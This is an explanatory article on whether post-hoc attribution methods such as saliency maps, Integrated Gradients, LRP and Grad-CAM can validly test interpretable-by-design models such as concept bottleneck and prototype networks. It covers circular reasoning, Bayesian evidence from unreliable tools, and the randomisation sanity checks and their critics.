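# Circularity in testing interpretable-by-design models with post-hoc attribution

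## What do "interpretable by design" and "post-hoc attribution" mean?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, through a chain of arithmetic too long for a person to follow. Interpretability research has two main approaches to explaining such outputs. One is to build the network so that part of its own computation can serve as the explanation. Such a model is called interpretable by design, inherently interpretable or self-explaining. The other approach, post-hoc attribution, leaves the network unchanged and applies a separate method after training to score how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For images, this method usually produces a saliency map, a picture of the scores over the pixels.

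Researchers often test whether a built-in explanation is true by running an attribution method on the model and checking whether the results agree. But other researchers doubt that attribution methods describe networks correctly, so it is unclear what agreement or disagreement proves.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the two approaches as rival schools. People who build interpretable models tend to hold that a model can be explained only if it was designed to be. People who work on post-hoc methods hold that even a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for a person to follow, can have a correct explanation, though finding it may be very hard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats interpretability as a property of a model and attribution as an operation on a single prediction. A model is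 interpretable to the extent that a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure. Attribution splits a prediction into one contribution per input feature. For example, a short linear formula is interpretable before anyone computes an attribution, and a heatmap over a photograph does not make the underlying network any easier to understand.

### Explanations built into the model

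A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as y = f(g(x)), where g maps an image x to a list of concept scores and f maps the scores to the label y. In their knee X-ray task, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. Because the label is predicted only from the concept scores, a person can read the scores as the grounds for the prediction, or overwrite one score and see how the prediction changes. An ordinary network is easy to convert into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when those units differ from the annotated concepts.

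Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the annotated concepts from images, and separately teaches f to predict labels from the annotations themselves. Only at test time does f receive the output of g.
- Sequential training teaches g in the same way, then teaches f on the scores that g actually produces.
- Joint training fits both functions at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, where the number λ sets how much the concepts count.

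As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary training that ignores concepts; as λ grows without limit, it approaches sequential training. The choice of training method affects what the scores mean. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but suffers from a mismatch, because f learns from clean annotations and then has to work with noisy predictions. Sequential training avoids that mismatch and still gives g no incentive to put label information into the scores, whereas joint training does. On a bird identification task, Koh and colleagues measured label errors of 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential one and 19.9% for the joint one, against 17.5% for a standard network. The joint model closes most of the gap because it can adjust its concepts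 to help predict the label. That freedom can also lead to concept leakage, where a score carries information about the label beyond what the concept itself covers.

How much of a CBM a person can read also depends on f, which was a single linear layer in the bird model but a small three-layer network in the knee model. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues object in *Interpretable by Design* (2022) that the step from concepts to label is a black box unless it is linear, and that linearity is often unrealistic.

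The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which many experiments on built-in explanations use. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colours and beak shapes. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, supplied each annotation, and the results were noisy. One worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 concepts. Later papers, such as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), reuse that set.

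Labels assigned per species are sometimes wrong for a particular photograph, because a branch may hide the belly, or because males, females and young birds of one species can differ in colour. Since the species fixes all 112 labels, a network could also get the wing colour right by recognising the species from the bird's head. Koh and colleagues report concept errors of 3.1% to 3.4% on CUB, but they also report an average ratio of positive to negative labels of about one to nine, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right roughly 90% of the time.

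A prototype network classifies an input by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) started this line of work with ProtoPNet, which was trained with only a species label for each image. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors. A prototype layer measures how closely parts of that grid resemble each stored prototype, and a final linear layer computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of the similarities. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a clay-colored sparrow, where one prototype seems to match the bird's head and others its throat, its feathers, and its abdomen and leg. The review *This looks like what?* (2025) describes training as alternating between three steps.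 The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes while holding the final layer fixed, the second replaces each prototype with an actual patch from a training image, and the third refits the final layer alone. The replacement step lets a person view a prototype, though the patch displayed comes from mapping a grid cell back to pixels.

Attention is a step inside many language models. Earlier layers turn each word into a vector hᵢ, and attention combines the vectors into a weighted sum Σ aᵢhᵢ, where the weights aᵢ are positive and add up to one. Madsen and colleagues accept that a large weight shows that a vector mattered, but not that the word at that position did. In the classic attention models, a recurrent network produces the vectors and can mix or move information between positions, so the vector at "film" may hold information the model took from "dreadful".

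A sparse head is a final layer or attention step with few enough non-zero weights for a person to read. The idea goes back to sparse linear models. Rudin gives the example of a scoring system that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It has five terms about age and prior arrests, each worth plus or minus one point. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. The learning algorithm found these points by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty for every non-zero coefficient, while allowing only whole numbers from −10 to 10. A reader already understands inputs such as age and prior arrests, but in a deep network the sparse head multiplies features that earlier layers have learned, so its weights are no clearer than those features.

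### How attribution methods score an input

Most attribution methods for neural networks start from the gradient. Let S(x) be the network's score for one class, say "gazelle", on the image x. The gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ measures how much the score would change after a tiny change to pixel i. Plotting it for every pixel gives the simplest saliency map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found such maps noisy, with many bright pixels that look randomly chosen to a human eye. They could not tell in advance whether the noise accurately shows what the network uses or comes from small, meaningless fluctuations in the gradient.

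Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the value of the pixel. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain how this product differs from the gradient alone, using a model of two investments in which the capital after ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. If someone has put $1,000 into the first and $10 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 100, so most of the final capital comes from the first. Both answers are correct, because the gradient describes sensitivity to a small change and the product describes a contribution to the total. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value zero, multiplying by the pixel value means a black ball can never appear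 on the map, however much the network relies on it.

Gradients have a further weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one variable. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both the gradient and Input×Gradient give x no credit, although x is the only thing that raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

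IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

For example, let F = x₁·x₂, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Points on the line between them have the form (α, 3α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α and averages 1.5 along the line. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals α and averages 0.5. Multiplying these averages by the distances 1 and 3 gives each variable 1.5, and the sum is 3, the output. Input×Gradient would give each variable 3, for a total of 6, twice the output.

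Completeness does not determine how the credit is divided between variables. Sundararajan and colleagues consider F = min(x₁, x₂) with the same input and baseline. Along the whole line, x₁ is the smaller number, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, switches the variables from baseline to input one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever variable moves second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets one half. Both attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

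Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), treats the output score as relevance and passes it back layer by layer, keeping the total the same. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed (its activation times the connecting weight). If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1, they receive 6 × 4/3 = 8 and 6 × (−1/3) = −2. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP gives exactly the same scores as Input×Gradient whenever the network's only non-linear step is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Agreement between the two methods on such a network is therefore no evidence that either is right.

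SmoothGrad reduces the visual noise in a gradient map by making many copies of the image, adding random noise to each, computing a gradient map for every copy and averaging the maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well on their images, and that the averaged map hardly changed beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye, since no one had a correct map to compare with.

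*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at a coarser scale. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. For each map Aᵏ, it averages the gradient of the class score over all grid positions to get a weight wₖ. The saliency map is ReLU(Σ wₖAᵏ), the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero. In two widely used networks, this map has only 14 × 14 cells, stretched over the whole image. It distinguishes classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, the map for "cat" covers the cat. To recover detail, the researchers multiply the map pixel by pixel with one from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. Its fine lines come from Guided Backpropagation, whose maps for the cat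 and the dog are nearly identical, so they carry less information about the class than their sharpness suggests.

Each of these methods requires a choice, such as a baseline, a path or a rule for sharing relevance, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. These highlights would help users, because sensible-looking ones signal a correct answer, but they have nothing to do with how the model reached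 it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgements of quality and human-made answer keys, which reflect people's ideas of what the model should do. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something and critics can always find a counterexample.

Rudin goes further and concludes from the same loss that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose explanations are "faithful to what the model actually computes", instead of explained black boxes. A completely faithful explanation of a black box would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that matches every output can misdescribe how the model works. For example, a model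 that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record might have an "explanation" that refers to race, because race correlates with both. Rudin also criticizes saliency maps, showing a pair for a photograph of a husky that look essentially the same whether the class is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, arguing that in many applications they are not, and cites a three-line rule list that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs.

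Jacovi and Goldberg do not accept that a model's explanations are faithful by design. They write that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified", and they cite attention as a cautionary example, since many researchers took it for an explanation before experiments cast doubt on it.

The disagreement narrows once we specify which part of a model is claimed to be interpretable. Rudin's scoring system consists entirely of five terms that a person can read. In most interpretable neural networks, as Madsen and colleagues observe, the designers have constrained only part of the network. In the bird CBM, a person can read the linear step from concepts to species exactly, but the step from pixels to concepts is an ordinary deep network. ProtoPNet does add up similarities to prototypes, and a convolutional network determines what counts as similar. Rudin is right about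 the readable parts. Claims about the rest need evidence, and Jacovi and Goldberg would subject them to the same tests as any post-hoc explanation. The most readily available test is a saliency map from pixels to concepts, which is one of the post-hoc methods that Rudin advises against trusting.

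## When is it circular to check one kind of explanation with the other?

Suppose a researcher computes a saliency map for the "black wing" score of a bird CBM and finds the bright pixels on the bird's head. The network seems to be guessing the wing colour from something other than the wing. Call a concept score well grounded if the network computes it from the part of the image that the concept names. The case against the "black wing" score then runs as follows:

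1. If the score is well grounded, the network computes it mainly from the pixels of the wing.
2. If the map is faithful to this network, the bright pixels are the ones from which the network computes the score.
3. The bright pixels lie on the head.
4. The map is faithful to this network.
5. Therefore the score is not well grounded.

Premises 1 and 2 follow from the definitions, and anyone can check premise 3 by looking at the picture. The dispute over attribution methods concerns premise 4. Without it, the argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that either the score is badly grounded or the map is unfaithful. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. As Bovens and Hartmann put it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, a result that conflicts with a hypothesis gives no compelling reason to reject it, because the blame could equally fall on the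 auxiliary theories, such as the theory of how the instrument works. Each map therefore tests the model and the tool together, and there are four possible situations:

| Concept score | Map | Where the map falls | What a researcher would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well grounded | Faithful | On the wing | Correctly, that the concept is sound |
| Badly grounded | Faithful | Off the wing | Correctly, that the concept is unsound |
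| Well grounded | Unfaithful | Anywhere | Wrongly, that the concept is unsound, if the map misses the wing |
| Badly grounded | Unfaithful | Anywhere | Wrongly, that the concept is sound, if the map happens to hit the wing |

Checking whether the map hits the wing rules out only one of the four possible situations. A miss rules out a well-grounded score with a faithful map, and a hit rules out a badly grounded score with a faithful map.

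Designers of attribution methods have met the same problem when evaluating their methods. Sundararajan and colleagues considered scoring a method by how much of its attribution falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. In one of their images, Integrated Gradients highlights a cabbage butterfly and part of the leaf it sits on. The method could be wrong, or the network could be using the leaf as evidence. They report that no empirical test they could think of separated a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model, so they argued from axioms instead. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) likewise calls it impossible to tell whether a wrong-looking heatmap comes from the method or from what the network has learned. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) adds that some decisions have several equally valid explanations, so a map can miss the marked region even when both the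 model and the method are working correctly.

Critics who call attribution methods fragile also have to assume that the model's reasoning is stable. They usually cite cases where slightly rewording a sentence changes the attributions but not the prediction. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the model's reasoning may have changed too. They trained a two-stage sentiment classifier in which one part selects about 20% of the words and the other sees only those words, so the selection shows which words reached the final decision. They then searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the prediction but changed the selection. The new selection shared no words with the original in 31.8% of sentences after changes to 10% of the words, and in 50.5% after changes to 20%. Because the search targeted such cases, these percentages do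 not describe ordinary rewordings, but they do show that a model can reach the same prediction for a similar sentence through different reasoning.

### Four faults that people call circular

A test is strictly circular when researchers trust an attribution method because it agrees with certain models, then use it to certify those same models. Suppose someone runs a new attribution method on several concept bottleneck models (CBMs), sees that the maps highlight the wings and beaks the concepts refer to, and concludes that the method works. A colleague later runs the method on the same CBMs and reports that the maps confirm the concepts. The colleague's reasoning is circular because the first researcher had to assume the concepts were sound to conclude that the method works.

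Checking an explanation against human annotations does not remove the circularity. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, observe that agreement with outside annotations confirms an explanation only if the model already tracks the world. They are writing about scientific models, but the same applies to a box drawn around a wing, which can validate a map only if the network uses wings. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) describes a "vicious cycle" in which people reject an explanation because it differs from their expectations, even though the model may work in an unexpected way.

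For example, Ju and colleagues trained a network to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced the questions with empty text, the network still gave its original answer in 64.0% of cases. A person would mark the question as essential, but a faithful attribution for this network would often give the question little weight.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of the respondents, 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

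A regress is a different fault, in which each tool needs another tool to validate it. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, describe this problem for the numerical scores that researchers use to grade explanations. A model produces a prediction, a method explains it, and a score grades the explanation. We can check the prediction against a label, but the explanation has no label, so neither does the grade. In their example, a network classifies handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, and two scores that both claim to measure faithfulness grade three attribution methods. The plain gradient ranks first on one score and last on the other. A third score could settle the disagreement, but it would need validating too. Madsen and colleagues conclude that, without guarantees, nobody could recognise a faithful post-hoc method if someone proposed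 one.

Researchers can also choose the measure that agrees with their claim. Ju and colleagues demonstrated how easy this is with a sentiment classifier and three attribution methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records how the prediction changes. Marg averages over likely replacements for the word. HEDGE scores a phrase while blanking out the rest of the sentence. The test changes words according to each method's ratings and measures how far the model's confidence falls, with a larger fall counting as better:

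| How the test changes the sentence | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the highest-rated words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the highest-rated words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Blanks out the low-rated words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best when the test changes the sentence the way the method does. Ju and colleagues explain that this happens because such a test is itself an attribution method. For example, a test that deletes only one word is leave-one-out. Switching measures can be legitimate, but the reason for switching has to hold whichever method scores best.

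Many tests that people call circular have none of these faults and simply use an unreliable tool. For example, running Grad-CAM on a CBM is not circular if the researcher's trust in Grad-CAM does not depend on CBMs. The result is weak evidence, and how weak depends on Grad-CAM's error rates.

Another objection is that the check is redundant. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) remark that researchers who judge attention weights by gradient-based measures might as well use those measures directly. The objection is fair for attention, because both methods give one weight per word. It has less force for concept bottlenecks, because a saliency map can show which parts of an image influenced the network but not that the network predicted the concept "black wing".

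### How far one map should move a belief

Bayes' rule makes the strength of the evidence exact. Suppose a researcher gives a concept a 50% chance of being well grounded, and suppose the tool gives an "off target" result for 90% of badly grounded concepts. The missing number is the false-alarm rate, the share of well-grounded concepts for which the tool also gives "off target". If that rate is 60%, then

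P(good | off) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%.

The result has lowered the researcher's belief by only ten points. Other false-alarm rates give very different answers:

| False-alarm rate | Belief after "off target" | Belief after "on target" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

With a rate of 90%, the tool responds to good and bad concepts alike, so its results should not count as evidence either way. In the middle row, the tool raises many false alarms, so an alarm is weak evidence that a concept is bad. An "on target" result from the same tool is fairly strong evidence that the concept is good, because only 10% of bad concepts would get one. Papers that use the same tool can therefore deserve different degrees of trust, depending on whether they report failed or successful maps.

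Researchers seldom know the false-alarm rate, so they are testing the concept and the tool jointly. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 10% (a good tool) or 90% (a useless one), whether or not the concept is good. Before the test, each of the four combinations of concept and tool has a probability of 25%. After one map gives an "off target" result, the probability that both are good falls to about 4%, and the other three combinations rise to about 32% each. The researcher's belief that the concept is good drops from 50% to 36%, and so does the belief that the tool is good.

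We can calculate the effect of strict circularity with the model of Bovens and Hartmann, in which an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random results. Suppose the tool has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable tool still highlights the wing 90% of the time, perhaps because it highlights whatever is in the middle of the picture. If the tool's reliability is independent of whether the concept is sound, a map that highlights the wing raises belief in the concept from 50% to 68%. If the only reason to trust the tool is that the concepts are sound, so that the tool is reliable exactly when they are, the same map raises belief to only 53%. Bovens and Hartmann find that such a link does not always weaken the evidence, and can even strengthen it for hypotheses that start out improbable. But independence does help a researcher who already believes in the model and wants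 a tool to confirm it.

### Agreement between several tools

Researchers can run several tools when one is unreliable. If the tools each have the 60% false-alarm rate described above and make their errors independently, two "off target" results lower belief in the concept to 31%, and three lower it to 23%. If the additional tools always repeat the first, belief stays at 40% however many the researcher adds.

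Two tools are independent in Bovens and Hartmann's sense if, once we know whether the concept is well grounded, the result of one gives no further clue to the result of the other. Attribution methods often fail this condition. On ReLU networks, Input×Gradient and the common version of LRP count as a single tool. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differ, but all three start from gradients of the same network and may go wrong on the same images. The number of methods is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. It would be better to check whether the methods fail on different cases, which is possible only where the right answer is known.

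Bovens and Hartmann also found that independence is not always preferable. If r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive result anyway, positive results from two independent instruments are stronger evidence than two from the same instrument only when (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than one half. When a and r are low, repeated positive results from one instrument are good evidence that its results are not random. This exception is of little use for saliency maps. Most attribution methods produce the same map every time for the same image and network, so a second run adds no information.

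Running one tool on many concepts can even weaken the evidence that a network's concepts are badly grounded. Suppose each concept has a 30% chance of being bad if training has left the network prone to badly grounded concepts, and a 5% chance otherwise. Suppose also that the tool has a 50% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable tool gives "off target" 90% of the time. In the model of Bovens and Hartmann, an "off target" result for the wing raises the probability that the network is prone to bad concepts from 50% to 56%. A second "off target" result, for the beak, lowers it to 53%, because repeated alarms make it more likely that the tool is unreliable. Long lists of failed maps from one method therefore deserve some suspicion.

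These calculations probably make attribution methods look more reliable than they are. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises the model for treating unreliable sources as random and for considering only full independence. Attribution methods tend to err systematically, as Guided Backpropagation does with its outlines of the cat and the dog. Two tools that both tend to highlight outlines would often agree, and their agreement would reflect that shared tendency more than how the network works.

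*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) notes that explanation methods often contradict one another on the same prediction. Some of these contradictions are only apparent because the methods measure different things. For example, a gradient measures sensitivity, while Integrated Gradients measures contribution. But if two methods are meant to measure the same thing about the same network and they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A researcher who then reports only the method that supports their claim has chosen the measure to fit the claim.

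### Calibration and the experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that physics has a regress of its own. As Perovic (2017) summarises it in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, scientists judge an instrument good because it produces good results, and judge the results good because a good instrument produced them. In Collins's view, calibration alone cannot break the circle, and an agreement from outside the experimental procedures ends it.

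Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but critics did not find them with their own detectors. People who believed in the waves could say that the critics' detectors were bad, and people who didn't could say the same of Weber's. According to Nautilus, critics also questioned whether Weber's apparatus could produce the narrow coincidences he reported, and by 1975 physicists agreed that he had not substantiated his claim.

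The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration lets physicists validate an instrument independently of how they interpret its results. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he adds that the gravity-wave case is not at all typical of physics experiments. He distinguishes it from other experiments by the adequacy of the surrogate signal, a known input that physicists feed into an apparatus to check whether it responds correctly.

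Bovens and Hartmann illustrate calibration with an archaeologist who doubts a dating technique and tries it on artefacts that have their dates chiselled into them. An attribution method can similarly be tried on a network whose use of the pixels is already known. Calibration of this kind can be quick. Suppose a researcher first tries the earlier tool, whose false-alarm rate is either 10% or 90%, on one concept known to be well grounded. If it correctly gives "on target", the chance that it is the good tool rises from 50% to 90%. A later "off target" result for the doubtful concept then lowers belief that the concept is well grounded to 17%, compared with 36% for the untested tool. With a second successful trial beforehand, belief would fall to 11%.

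Calibration against a known case requires knowing which features influence the particular model's prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes these from the features that determine the correct answer in the data. Hedström and colleagues warn that even artificial datasets, where the experimenter knows which features matter, may not reflect how the trained network decides.

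The calibration case also has to resemble the case in doubt. A tool's error rate on a small artificial network may be quite different from its error rate on a large one trained on photographs, so attribution is more like the gravity-wave dispute than like most physics. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input. A method could then be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, and a calibration result would apply only within the region where it was measured.

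Some progress is possible even without known cases. Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), describes how scientists had to choose a thermometric fluid before they had any independent measure of temperature. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers did much better. Hedström and colleagues propose a similar test for scores of explanation quality. A score should barely change when they add slight noise to the input or the network, but change a lot when they severely disrupt either one. Such a test can expose a bad score, but it can't show that a score is good, since a score may be consistently wrong. Hedström and colleagues accept this and claim to test only reliability.

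### Can an imperfect instrument still inform?

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists routinely learn from approximate models and can learn from post-hoc explanations too, provided that they admit the explanations' limits and test what they suggest. The middle row of the Bayesian table supports this, because even a poor tool with a 60% false-alarm rate shifts belief. It does not support using a tool whose error rates nobody has estimated. Oh cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. A method that does no better than guessing belongs in the bottom row, and admitting its limits does not make its results informative. Oh's defence excludes such a method, because it covers only methods that researchers have validated for the task at hand.

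The defence also depends on whether a hypothesis drawn from the map can be tested independently. In Oh's scientific examples, an explanation suggests a hypothesis about a disease or a molecule, which researchers can then test in the laboratory without relying on the explanation. Oh and Jin hold that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model cannot establish how the phenomenon works. It can at most suggest a possible account, and further evidence must come from elsewhere, such as established theory or interventions on the phenomenon.

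A built-in explanation describes the network itself, and researchers can intervene on a network far more easily than on a disease. If a map highlights the bird's head, they have good reason to cover the head, then the wing, and see which change affects the "black wing" score. Even this test is imperfect because, as Sundararajan and colleagues warn, a score can drop simply because the network never saw such an image in training. Few training photographs show a bird with a grey square covering its wing.

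## How far can attribution methods themselves be trusted?

Nobody knows the general false-alarm rate of attribution methods, so researchers look for other signs that a method is unreliable. Some scramble the network and check whether the attribution map changes. Others delete the pixels that the map ranks highest, or prove limits on what a whole class of methods can reveal. The field has no agreed standard. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use numerical measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

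### Randomisation tests

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers leaves it unable to recognise anything, so a saliency map that describes how the network works should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

For the first test, they took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 stages, working from the output end towards the pixels. After each stage they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, and repeated the test on smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. They compared maps by the rank order of the pixel scores, with and without their signs, and by two measures of visual similarity, including the structural similarity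 index (SSIM).

The second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those labels right. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than guessing on new images. A method that explains how images relate to labels should produce different maps for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the first test their maps did not change however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline stayed visible after several stages, although the signed scores lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by pixel values, so the image shows through even when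 the gradient is meaningless. Grad-CAM's result was also less clear than a simple pass, because its maps on the ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image. The detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looks very similar to that of Guided Backpropagation. A saliency map can therefore trace the outline of a wing convincingly without containing any information about the network.

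*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traces the fault to the altered backward pass. In many methods that change how gradients are computed, the scores converge towards the same pattern as they pass back through the layers, so the map keeps little information about what the later layers computed. Methods that use the true gradient, or that only observe the network's outputs, do not have this fault. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same division in its experiments, where every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is more charitable. It suggests that the altered methods show information from the input that the network used, and that people are wrong to read the result as a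 score for each pixel.

### Criticism of the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounded the 2018 results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even a random network may respond to it, and correct maps of the random and trained networks would then look alike. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two correct maps must differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they paired two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In their example maps, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different results for random ones.

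These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, but not that it does so on ordinary photographs. A picture of a single bird is more like the ImageNet images on which the method failed than like a picture of an espresso beside a baboon.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that different tests favour different methods. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on randomisation tests. But when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches, these methods were much better than the gradient, Input×Gradient or Integrated Gradients at finding the parts that mattered to the prediction.

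Binder and colleagues explain the gap partly by noise. A method scores well on a randomisation test if its map changes when the network is randomised. A method that drew new random pixels for each network would therefore get an excellent score, because unrelated noise patterns are uncorrelated. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which may be one reason gradient maps pass so easily.

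The other reason is that a randomised network can still resemble the original. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also stay much the same. Parts of the image that the lower layers don't respond to, such as the smooth surface of a lake, stay irrelevant whatever happens in the layers above. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, Binder and colleagues' theorem gives only about a 3% chance that random weights let the less active group contribute more to the next unit. They conclude that the tests can show whether randomisation affects a method at all, but should not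 be used to rank the methods that pass.

Whether a method passes also depends on the threshold. In *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, Sriram and Conati (2023) counted a map as changed if its SSIM with the original fell below 0.99, where 1 means identical. They randomised one layer at a time in five networks, using 900 images, and all seven methods passed, including the two that failed in 2018. The threshold is lenient, because people rate two images with an SSIM just below 0.99 as nearly the same. Sriram and Conati also report, citing *When Explanations Lie*, that the 2018 experiments used flawed code for those two methods, so a programming error may explain some of the original result.

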